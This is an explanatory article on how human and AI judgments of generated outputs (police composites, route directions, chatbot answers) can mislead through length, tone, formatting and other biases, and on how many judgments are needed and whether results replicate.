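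When a standard image model had only the description, face-recognition software matched its picture to the right person 0.6% of the time. With the description, a sketch and a blurred image, the best version of *IdentiFace* reached 66% at the first attempt and 84% after repeated edits. But no witness took part in these tests. Liu and colleagues produced all three inputs automatically from the target's photograph. In place of a witness's judgement, they used rules based on a score of the face's similarity to the target, which a real witness would not have. The rules undid an edit if it lowered this score and the software still found no match.

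They also ran 24 trials with volunteers, of which 20 succeeded. A trial counted as a success if either of two face-recognition programs ranked the target first among about 18,000 faces. The volunteers had the target's photograph in front of them, so the trials tested whether people could steer the system towards a face they could see. They didn't test memory, which is the main difficulty for a witness, or how repeatedly looking at photographs of other people affects it. All four failures involved the same two targets, for whom the programs kept returning the same wrong face, an error that in an investigation could point to the wrong person.

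After a shooting in November 2025, police in Goodyear, Arizona, released an AI-generated image that looked like a mugshot of a middle-aged man in a beanie. PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025) reported that it carried a notice saying it was AI-generated, based on witness statements, and "does not depict a real person". The department's artist, Mike Bonasera, draws the face by hand, then uses an AI tool to make it photorealistic, according to Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* (2025). The department had also used an AI image in an attempted kidnapping case that April. Neither image had led to an arrest when Gizmodo published *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated Mugshots to Sketch Crime Suspects*.

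In a fuller version of the Police1 article, reposted by Stirm Group, Bonasera said that the public engaged more with the AI picture than with ordinary sketches. He also acknowledged the concern that the picture might make the police seem surer of the suspect's appearance than they were. The concern is reasonable because a photorealistic picture has to show details that a pencil sketch can leave vague, such as the skin and the exact shape of the nose. If the witness remembers only a heavy jaw and a hat, the model has to invent everything else, and it draws the invented parts as sharply as the remembered ones, so the viewer can't tell them apart.

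A face can also look real without resembling anyone in particular. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that people can barely distinguish AI-generated faces from real ones and overestimate their ability to do so. A composite that looks like a photograph is therefore no evidence that the witness remembered the face well.

An experiment could show whether realism helps or misleads, which two open cases and a rise in public interest cannot. Researchers could make a pencil version and a photographic version of each composite, ask one group how accurate each looks, and ask people who know the targets to name them. If the photographic versions looked more accurate but produced no more correct names, or produced more wrong ones, Bonasera's critics would be right.

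### Directions that read well

Like the organisers of the GIVE Challenge, Zhao and colleagues recorded whether people managed to follow directions, and also had the same people rate the directions for mistakes. The table covers the 340 routes on which they tested every kind of directions. EnvDrop and Speaker-Follower are models that learned from examples, while Crafty fills in ready-made sentences. The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into some of the directions written by people, such as changing "left" to "right".

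| Directions | Average length (words) | Rating (1–5) | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54 | 4.25 | 75.1% |
| Human, with steps dropped, repeated or shuffled | 52 | 3.85 | 62.6% |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 3.83 | 47.7% |
| Human, with direction words swapped | 55 | 3.67 | 58.9% |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 3.64 | 42.3% |
| Crafty | 71 | 3.48 | 43.6% |
| Human, with objects swapped | 55 | 3.33 | 51.3% |

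The undamaged human directions came first on both measures. Below them the order breaks down. People rated EnvDrop's directions higher than human directions with the lefts and rights mixed up, but they were 11 percentage points less likely to arrive. Each figure comes from about 1,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Across all seven kinds, ratings and arrivals correlate at about 0.76, but without the undamaged human directions the correlation falls to about 0.38. (Seven is a very small number of points for a correlation.)

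One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues asked whether there were mistakes, and a 22-word set of directions can leave out a lot without containing many mistakes. As with captions, people may notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. A walker who reads "turn left" and finds a wall on the left knows that the directions are wrong and can work out that she should turn right, but she has nothing to correct if the directions don't mention the turn.

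These raters had tried to follow the directions, but raters in some newer evaluations do not. For *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), three evaluators rated each of 640 sets of directions that a model had written and people had already checked. The evaluators watched a first-person video of the route, looked at a map of it, and scored five qualities, including accuracy about turns and landmarks, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 5.2, which the paper presents as confirmation of consistently high quality.

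That conclusion is too strong. Somebody who has just watched the video knows which door "the door on the left" refers to, but a walker might see three doors on the left. Directions can also have a good average score despite a serious fault. If they score 6 on four of the qualities and 2 on geometry, they average 5.2 but could still send the walker the wrong way. In Zhao and colleagues' study, human directions received an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, but a quarter of the attempts to follow them failed.

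The gap between looks and correctness is wider when a model draws the route. In *PlanViz*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked image models to draw routes, among other things, and scored correctness and visual quality separately from 0 to 1. A correct route had to meet requirements people wrote for each task, such as visiting certain places in a certain order. FLUX.1 dev's new route pictures scored 0.95 for visual quality and 0.10 for correctness. Of the four models with the best-looking routes, three scored 0.10 or less for correctness. Seedream 4.5 had the highest correctness score, 0.81, but 13 of the other 17 models made better-looking pictures.

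An AI judge gave these scores, but on a sample its correctness scores closely tracked those of ten human annotators (correlations of 0.88 and 0.92). Correctness was much higher when GPT-5.6 wrote a program to draw each picture. It rose to 0.99 for new routes and 0.75 for changes to existing pictures, not counting programs that failed to produce a picture. So a polished picture shows that a model can draw, but it doesn't show that the model can plan a route.

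### Possible routes and shortest routes

A route can meet the requirements and still be a poor one. Suppose a courier has four stops, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square. Driving from A to B or from C to D takes 10 minutes. Driving from B to C or from D to A takes 30 minutes because the bridges there are slow. The fast diagonal roads, from A to C and from B to D, take 12 minutes each.

The tidy loop around the square, A–B–C–D–A, takes 10 + 30 + 10 + 30 = 80 minutes. The route A–B–D–C–A crosses over itself and looks like a mistake on the map, but it takes 10 + 12 + 10 + 12 = 44 minutes. A judge who sees only the map would probably choose the loop, which is a possible route but takes almost twice as long as necessary.

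With four stops there are only three different round trips, so a judge with the driving times could compare them all. With *n* places, the number is

(n − 1)! / 2

where (n − 1)! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n − 1. The courier can treat any place as the start and visit the others in any order, and the division by two is there because each loop is the same length in both directions. Ten places give 181,440 possible orders. At one per second, a judge would need about 50 hours to look at them all. Twenty places give about 6 × 10^16, and even a computer checking a billion per second would need nearly two years.

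A program can find the quickest route without checking them all. Once it has found the quickest way to visit a particular group of stops and finish at a particular one, it can discard every slower way of doing so. For 20 stops, this reduces the work to a few hundred million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

For larger problems, a program may be able to calculate a limit that no route can beat. Every stop on a round trip needs one road in and one road out. At each of the courier's four stops, the two quickest roads take 10 and 12 minutes, which makes 88 minutes for all four. That total counts every road twice, once at each end, so no round trip can take less than 44 minutes. The route that looked like a mistake takes exactly 44, which proves that it is the best possible without a search through the alternatives. The limit is usually somewhat lower than the best route's time, but it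 still shows how far from the best a proposed route could be. If a model proposes a route of 104 minutes and no route can take less than 100, the proposal is at most 4% slower than the best route, even if nobody knows which route that is.

A human judge can see that a route visits every stop and uses roads that exist, and she may know that one of the bridges is closed this week. But she can only guess whether a 20-stop route is the shortest. The program can prove that it is, but only for the driving times in its data. If the data omit the bridge closure, the program may prove that a route across the closed bridge is the shortest.

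### What a good result can hide

Outcome checks are worth their expense because they can show that a whole panel of judges is wrong. Zhao and colleagues had people follow route directions and found that they were less likely to arrive with EnvDrop's than with human ones whose lefts and rights were wrong. The study's raters could not have discovered this by discussing the directions. Results can also be compared from year to year, whereas a likeness score of 60 may mean something different to the next panel.

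But the result of using a composite or a set of directions depends on more than its quality. In 2007 a victim in Blackpool built an EvoFIT composite of her attacker, and officers showed it to visitors in the park where the attack had happened. Two of them named him, and he was later convicted. If those two had stayed at home that evening, the same composite might have counted as a failure. A capable walker can also reach the destination despite bad directions. This kind of luck evens out over many trials, but a single outcome may be weak evidence of the output's quality.

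A composite can be compared with the offender's face only if the offender is found, and in the Humberside trial, 40% of composites led to no identification. Any comparison between composites and arrested suspects therefore leaves out the cases where the composite may have failed worst.

An outcome check also covers only the results that someone chose to record. Building a composite might alter the witness's memory and make her more likely to pick the wrong person from an identity parade later, and a naming test would never show it. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* tested this with 84 people who built a face feature by feature, 80 who used a whole-face system and 81 who built none. The whole-face system did not lead to more misidentifications than the older feature-by-feature system.

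Counting arrivals doesn't measure a route's safety, comfort or cost. Two walkers may both reach the station, one along a lit street and the other along a canal path in the dark. Researchers could also count injuries, but they would need enormous trials to detect rare ones. If a route injures one walker in 10,000, researchers would expect about one injury in 11,886 attempts, the number in Zhao and colleagues' study, and could easily see none. An experienced local who says "don't walk there at night" may be the better source on such risks.

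Comfort is harder still to measure, because only the walker can say whether a walk was pleasant. Cost is easy to measure but has to be weighed against time. If one route takes 40 minutes and is free, and another takes 30 and has a £5 toll, somebody has to decide what ten minutes are worth before a program can choose between them. A plumber on her way to an emergency and a retired couple on a day out would rightly give different answers.

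## Which irrelevant features sway judges?

Whether a feature should count depends on what the judge is assessing. A confident tone helps a sales pitch, but it doesn't make a medical answer more accurate. Researchers have measured several influences, such as telling readers that a poem is AI-generated, that shift verdicts without clearly improving the quality being judged. These influences work in different ways, so a remedy for one may not work on another.

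### Confident tone

People tend to take confidence as a sign that a speaker knows the answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers gave language models of the time hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Because a change of tone might also change the facts, the researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

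| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked cautious answers as wrong about three times as often as authoritative ones. The researchers, however, counted the authoritative answers as wrong about twice as often. Their count is rough, because it covers only about 60 answers per instruction and they knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

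In a newer experiment with 210 people, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages about placing a puzzle piece and rated how likely the placement was to be correct. The average rating was 67.3 out of 100 when the messages described the placement plainly and 56.1 when they hedged. Only 36% of the placements were correct, so the lower ratings were more accurate. Hedging also widened the gap between ratings of correct and incorrect placements from 16.8 to 27.7 points. But in another version, labeled "self-hedged", the messages sounded just as unsure and the gap was only 8.8 points. Hedging probably helps a judge only when it appears where mistakes are more likely.

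### Length and formatting

Judges can mistake length for thoroughness, as they may have done with long captions. Bold text and lists also make an answer look organised before anyone has read it.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people then compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Length may not fully explain this, because the chatbots that gave short answers may also have been worse in other ways.

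In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to separate these influences using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. They analysed length, formatting and language together and accounted for which models had written the answers. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 52% win rate. The figure for bold text was 11.0%, or a win rate of about 53%. It rose to 27.0% when they analysed bold text without the other features. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of lists and headings, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effects of the others.

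The link between bold text and votes was much weaker when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting (3.1%, against 15.8% after a single exchange). These people may have been reading more closely by then, but they had also chosen to continue the conversation, so they may have differed from the other voters from the start.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length affects how lawyers judge legal documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. The better document was nearly always longer. For 300 pairs, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to roughly reverse the difference in word count, and twelve of the lawyers judged these pairs again. The excellent document won 70.3% of the original comparisons but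 only 43.7% when it was the shorter of the two.

If length helped the excellent document in the first round exactly as much as it hurt it in the second, its win rate without any length advantage would be halfway between the two rates, at 57.0%. Length would then account for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about two-thirds. The size of the length gap hardly mattered. Across all the original comparisons, made by 51 lawyers, the better document won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. The lawyers may have noticed which document was longer without caring how much longer it was.

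### Position on the screen

Position bias is easier to correct than bias toward length or a confident tone, because showing the answers in random order cancels it on average. Suppose two answers are equally good, but whichever is on the left gets an extra 5 percentage points. Answer A wins 55% of its votes on the left and 45% on the right, so if a coin toss decides the side, it wins 50% overall. If judges instead favor A by 5 points because it is longer or sounds more confident, it wins 55% on either side, and random order doesn't change that.

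Individual votes still depend on the coin toss, so randomising turns the bias into noise.

On Compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94% of the votes, so voters showed no measurable overall preference for either side, though some could still favour the left and others the right. Order seems to matter more when judges see the answers one after the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people read or listen to pairs of chatbot answers in sequence and rate each from 1 to 100. Participants rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first.

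Order can also matter within an answer. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French website's data, warns that the opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much. Swapping the two answers doesn't correct this, because each keeps its own opening.

### Fluency

Text that is easy to read also tends to seem truer. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite psychological research in which people judged whether a statement was true partly by how easy it was to take in. They worry that researchers overlook this effect when asking people to rate facts on a scale. Of 19 sampled papers from leading medical journals, 9 had used such ratings to assess whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

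In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), people judged answers with deliberate flaws and rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Careful readers can see a grammatical mistake in the text, but to spot a false date they have to know the correct one or look it up.

Fluency probably matters less when judges compare two current models, because both usually write well. Even in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, in 2023, fewer than 1% of answers overall had grammar or spelling mistakes. In the Compar:IA votes, two of the three standard readability scores had no clear link with winning, and the third was associated with only 3.4% higher odds of winning. But those scores depend on features such as word and sentence length, so they may miss much of what makes a text easy to follow. When both answers are fluent, their fluency can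 still hide errors in both.

### A good impression that spreads

Judges often have to score several qualities separately, such as relevance and accuracy. In the halo effect, a judge's overall impression of an output influences every score. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing crowd workers answers that the same model had written for different requests. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and the instructions told the workers to judge the facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked these answers as containing more factual errors. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since they gave the misplaced answer the lower overall score more than 97% of the time.

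The halo effect seems to be stronger in some tasks than in others. It may have been strong among Porter and Machery's poetry readers, whose scores for different qualities correlated at 0.77. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that in human ratings of several kinds of generated text, most pairs of qualities correlated at less than 0.5. This may be because a judge can check whether a text covers the data it was supposed to describe, but not whether a poem is beautiful. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, though, because a skilled writer may be good at several things at once.

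Scores for different qualities are less correlated when people judge each quality in a separate task, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, but running several tasks costs more. Separate scoring also may not make people's verdicts more accurate. *Style Over Substance* reports that it made AI judges considerably better but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

The questions judges are asked can change their overall impression of the work. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check for a list of errors before giving an overall score, those errors were more closely related to the score than they were for people who hadn't seen the list. This is useful if the list covers what matters, but it could lead judges to neglect anything left off it.

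### Long sessions

A judge's standards can change during a session because of fatigue or anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgments. If the first ten poems are terrible, the eleventh may get a 6 for being merely competent, whereas after ten masterpieces it might have got a 3.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in three people labelling the sentiment of texts. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, but by the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. Agreement also fell most steeply in the later batches. This suggests inattentive labelling, but an uneven mix of texts could produce the same pattern. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label makes up 60% of the texts and the others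 20% each, the average is about 1.8 without any fatigue.

Pictures with known answers give clearer evidence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed individual people as they sorted pictures into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. These people aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for their clear changes in accuracy. Average accuracy was 94.9%.

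Short sessions may avoid the problem. Broukhim and colleagues' participants got faster over 20 comparisons, but their ratings didn't drift up or down.

Shuffling the items helps with drift, as it does with position. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether the phrasing in passages from research papers was annoying. One of them labelled 5.6% of the passages from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. Because passages from different groups of papers appeared in random order, the change raised the rate for every group. The researchers could still compare the groups, but the overall rate depended on the day.

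### Correcting a win rate for style

Length and formatting stay with an answer wherever it appears, so public leaderboards try to remove their influence with a calculation known as style control. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry strengths that Arena uses to rank AI models. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. With style control,

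log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (style of A − style of B)

A computer finds the model strengths and the length weight that best fit all the votes. It can separate strength from style because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. If model A does better against model B on requests where A's answer is longer, the calculation attributes that difference to length.

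Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. Its odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. If A's greater length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.105 corresponds to odds of about 1.11, or a win rate of 1.11 / 2.11 = 52.6%, so most of A's apparent lead comes from length. The 0.30 is realistic. Arena published a weight of 0.249 for length in 2024, so a length difference of 1.2 standard deviations would account for it.

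*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the method to correct an AI judge that favoured long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied it to human votes on Arena, where it has been the default since May 2025. Arena's version adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

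Style control, the correction for style, can change a ranking substantially. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. It also had a large effect on the image-captioning results in *VisionArena* (2024), which ranked models that can interpret pictures.

The weights for individual features are much less dependable. Arena found that length mattered most and formatting had only minor effects. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text had larger weights than length, but in the second round length had the largest weight and bold text had almost none. Each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes, and the effects of features that usually appear together are hard to separate. A leaderboard may therefore give a reasonable estimate of style's overall effect but not of the effect of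 a single feature, such as bold headings.

### Can the correction remove real merit?

Longer answers may win because they are better. Suppose one answer about treating a burn recommends cool running water, and another also says how long to keep the burn under the water and when to see a doctor. The second is longer because it contains more useful advice. If judges consistently prefer such answers, the calculation will give length a large weight, and correcting for length will then remove some of the credit for good advice.

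Some evidence from Compar:IA fits this objection. Among answers of below-average length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. That makes sense if the first extra paragraph gives readers something they need and the tenth doesn't, although judges might also just dislike answers that look too short.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting a ranking of 38 models for style did not bring it closer to the models' results on tests of ability, which it should have done if style were only a distraction. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. The uncorrected ranking correlated with the index at 0.72 and the ranking corrected for formatting at 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance. Correcting for length and language as well lowered the correlation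 to 0.64. But the tests don't measure whether an explanation is clear, so the result can't show that the judges were rewarding real merit.

The experiment with lawyers can't show whether judges reward padding or substance, because a model that has to write a longer document may add useful analysis. A cleaner experiment would compare three answers to the same question. The first makes four useful points in 100 words, the second makes the same four points in 200 words, and the third makes eight useful points in 200 words. Judges are rewarding padding if they prefer the second to the first, and substance if they prefer the third to the second, since those two are the same length.

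Researchers have already used similar designs to study tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations, independently of whether they contained errors. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied confidence and detail separately.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of length and formatting. An AI made people's posts longer and changed their layout but left the content largely intact. Readers trusted the new versions no more or less than the originals, although a pilot with 20 people had suggested they would trust them more. Trusting a post isn't the same as preferring one answer to another, but the result is some evidence that extra length and formatting don't always impress people.

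Formatting may make a response more useful even when the content is identical, because headings can help readers find what they need. Researchers could test this by timing people as they look for a fact in formatted and unformatted versions, or by counting their mistakes as they follow a recipe in each. If judges preferred the formatted version but people were no faster or more accurate with it, its advantage would be purely visual.

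Until someone runs such experiments, neither ranking is correct for every purpose. A person choosing a chatbot will get its answers with their usual length and layout, so the uncorrected ranking may better predict what she will like. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

### What expertise and rubrics change

Presentation matters to expert judges too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians. In the 5,168 comparisons where clinicians also rated both answers on several qualities, length, clarity and completeness together predicted their preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value).

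Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but completeness can matter more than that label implies. An answer about chest pain that leaves out the signs of a heart attack could kill someone. The clinicians also seldom chose an answer they considered worse on safety. The preferred answer had the lower score for accuracy in 2.1% of comparisons and for harmlessness in 4.0%. In another 42%, the two answers had the same score for harmlessness, so that score could not have decided the choice. This suggests that presentation often decides between answers that seem equally safe. But the same clinician gave all the ratings in each comparison, so a halo effect may have made the preferred answer seem safer than it was.

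A rubric, a list of specific things to give or take away points for, should direct attention to substance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lawyers using rubrics scored the better document higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 66.9% when they simply chose between two documents. However, the test favoured direct comparison. Always picking the longer document in the original pairs would have been right 99.3% of the time, so if rubrics made the lawyers pay less attention to length, that alone would have lowered their accuracy. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, which would have shown whether this happened.

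There is less evidence about tone. In their own checks, Hosking and colleagues found many errors that the crowd workers had missed, so careful checking evidently helps. They suggest that trained judges with precise instructions and good examples would be misled less often, but they didn't test this. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one separately, so that the judge is less likely to be swayed by the prose.

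## How many judgments are needed, what do they cost, and can the result be repeated?

Even if judges ignored length, tone and formatting, their votes could still mislead, because judges differ in taste and sometimes change their minds. A model that wins 56 of 100 votes may be better than its rival, or it may have won by chance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many votes are needed to tell which.

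### The price of a small difference

The number depends on the preference margin, which is how far a model's win rate in pairwise comparison lies from 50%. A 56% win rate is a margin of 0.06. Lee gives the formula

judgments needed = 2.63 / margin²

With n judgments, chance typically shifts a win rate near 50% by about 0.5/√n. This standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the models are equal, so they disregard any result within 1.96 standard errors of 50%. To have a 90% chance of a result outside that range, the margin (the true win rate's distance from 50%) must be 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Setting the margin equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives n = (1.62/margin)².

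Because the margin is squared, a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments.

| Win rate | Judgments needed | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 26 | 2 | 26 |
| 70% | 66 | 5.5 | 66 |
| 60% | 263 | 22 | 263 |
| 56% | 731 | 61 | 731 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 548 | 6,575 |

A large gap between two models takes few judgments to detect, however good both models are. In Lee's data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the stronger model in the median pair had a win rate of 82%, which takes only 26 judgments to confirm.

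Comparing similar models takes more judgments, and longer outputs take longer to judge, so the two effects multiply. Confirming a 52% win rate takes 25 times as many judgments as confirming a 60% one. If each judgment also takes an hour instead of five minutes, the total cost rises 300-fold. At £12 an hour, confirming a 52% win rate costs £6,575 with five-minute judgments and £78,900 with hour-long ones. Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 caption comparisons, almost enough to confirm one 52% win rate, but they were ranking 14 models, which left roughly 60 to 70 comparisons per pair.

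A 52% win rate matters more to developers, who improve models in small steps, than to a user choosing a chatbot, who can probably ignore it. If each of ten successive improvements wins 52% of the time against the version before, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the last version a 69% win rate over the original. Comparing those two directly would take only about 73 judgments, but it wouldn't show which of the ten changes had helped.

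A small study can mislead when the difference between two models is small. If one model's true win rate is 52%, a study with 100 judgments would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time. The better model's observed win rate would have to reach about 60% to count as significant, so a significant result in its favour would greatly exaggerate its lead. About one in eight significant results would favour the worse model. An inconclusive result from such a study is not evidence that the models are equal.

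Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin between two models before paying for a full study. In his example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies that the full study needs 731. But with so small a pilot, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full study would need only 66 judgments, and below 50%, the other model would be the better one. A pilot of this size can therefore reveal a large gap but is too imprecise for planning a study of a small one.

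### How many comparisons are close?

Lee counted how often two models were close, meaning that one's win rate over the other fell between 40% and 60%. This happened in 6 of 34 pairs of chat models (17.6%), 710 of 5,016 image comparisons (14.2%) and 27 of 66 pairs of models that write code (41%). The share was highest for code even though the judges could run the programs. The median close pair of chat models would need 506 judgments, and the median close comparison of images or code would need more than 1,000.

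These shares are rough, especially for images and code, where Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, the measured win rate between two equal models would fall outside 40–60% about a third of the time, and a true win rate of 70% would appear as 40–60% about as often. Each image comparison also covered a single request, whereas the chat and code figures cover many.

The number of judgments needed is often higher than the formula gives, because Lee discards ties. Ties made up a median of 21% of votes on close chat pairs. At that rate, collecting 6,575 votes with a winner would take about 8,300 total votes.

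Extra votes also help less if they aren't independent. If some common influence made any two votes correlate at just 0.001, the uncertainty in the win rate would never fall below about 1.6 percentage points, however many people voted. No study could then detect a 55% win rate with Lee's 90% reliability. Lee found almost no effect of correlation between votes on the same request, but nearly every request in his data appeared only once for each pair of models, so his check could hardly have detected one. The check also didn't cover repeat votes by the same person.

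### Can a better choice of requests save judgments?

Suppose people make ten equally common kinds of request. Two models tie on nine of them, and model A wins 70% of the time on the tenth, legal questions. A's overall win rate is 52%, so a study that samples all ten kinds needs 6,575 judgments to confirm that A is better. A researcher who already knew to test legal questions could confirm A's advantage on them with 66. Even if it took a few hundred judgments to find that advantage first, the total would be far below 6,575.

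Now suppose A wins 52% of the time on every kind of request. No kind shows a larger difference than the others, so the judgments used to look for one are mostly wasted. Lee proves that if researchers can't count on the difference being concentrated in certain kinds of request, they can do little better than sample each kind in proportion to how common it is.

He also tested the search strategy on recorded votes. On Chatbot Arena, it brought no improvement on average and sometimes made detecting a difference less likely. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with several human judgments on each, it raised the average chance of detection from 6.7% to 8.1%, mostly because of a few pairs of models.

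Lee recommends fixed question sets such as MT-Bench when the budget is small, because results for a given pair of models varied less from question to question on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena. He says such sets also produce larger margins, but his figures are mixed. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena, and close pairs were slightly more common on MT-Bench (3 of 15). This may be because the two collections contain different pairs of models. A fixed set also measures something narrower, since a model can be better on 80 chosen questions and no better on what people usually ask.

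### Asking the same question again

The formula gives the chance that a study will detect a difference, assuming that new judges behave like the old ones. Researchers can test that assumption by repeating a study with other people, as the multi-laboratory project ReproHum has done for human evaluations of computer-written text. Its organisers had trouble finding studies to repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported that only 13% of papers had low enough barriers to repeating their studies.

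*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight attempts to repeat parts of six studies. The laboratories had detailed information from the original researchers and followed a common procedure.

| What the judges assessed | Judges | Did the systems keep their order? |
|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | Yes, with nearly identical scores |
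| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 120 in each repeat | Yes, in both repeats |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | Yes, but with lower scores |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | Yes in one repeat, no in the other |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | No, the top system came last |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | No |

Some of these reversals matter more than others. In the study of overall summary quality, chance could easily explain the reversal, because the two systems' average ranks were close in the original study (1.38 and 1.57, where lower is better) and nearly equal in the repeat (1.49 and 1.46). In the study of rewritten sentences, one system's score fell from 90 to 46 out of 100, which is much harder to explain by chance.

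The study of scientific definitions shows how much the results can change when different people judge the same work. In the original, published by Tal August, Katharina Reinecke and Noah Smith in 2022, two judges decided whether each of 300 definitions written by three programs contained a factual error. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, gave the same definitions to two new judges.

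| Program | Both judges found an error (original) | Both judges found an error (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original judges found the SVM reranker by far the most accurate program, while the new ones found all three about equally bad. Since the definitions were the same, the whole change must come from the judges and their working conditions. Some of the original judges were also authors on the study. The new judges were two doctoral students in psychology, both fluent but non-native English speakers, who used a rebuilt version of the website. They spent about three hours judging, or 36 seconds per definition, although they were instructed to look up anything they didn't know.

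The two judges also said they had trouble with incomplete or slightly inaccurate definitions. If they counted many of these as wrong, the figures would have risen most for programs that made few outright mistakes, which is the pattern in the table. They agreed with each other less than the original pair had (an alpha of 0.47, compared with 0.59), and they barely agreed on how serious the errors were (0.13, compared with 0.55).

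Florescu and colleagues also gave the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to two people trained in physics. These pairs agreed better about whether a definition contained an error, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.79, but not always about how serious the error was. Belz and colleagues also tried AI judges, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three programs' definitions. This puts the programs in the same order as the original evaluation did, which makes the original ranking more believable, unless the AI judges tend to miss the same errors as the original judges.

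More definitions wouldn't have solved this problem. The formula is based on the number of judgments, but 600 judgments from two people still reflect only those two people's ideas of what an error is.

Across three years of repeated studies, Belz and colleagues found that results were more repeatable when studies had more judges, asked for comparisons instead of separate ratings, and offered only a few possible answers. The two least repeatable results came from counting tasks. For example, the number of redundancies that judges counted in a text changed enormously from one panel to another. Researchers often give simple questions to large crowds and hard ones to a few people, so these features tend to occur together. With only 26 sets of studies, nobody can yet say how much each feature helps by itself.

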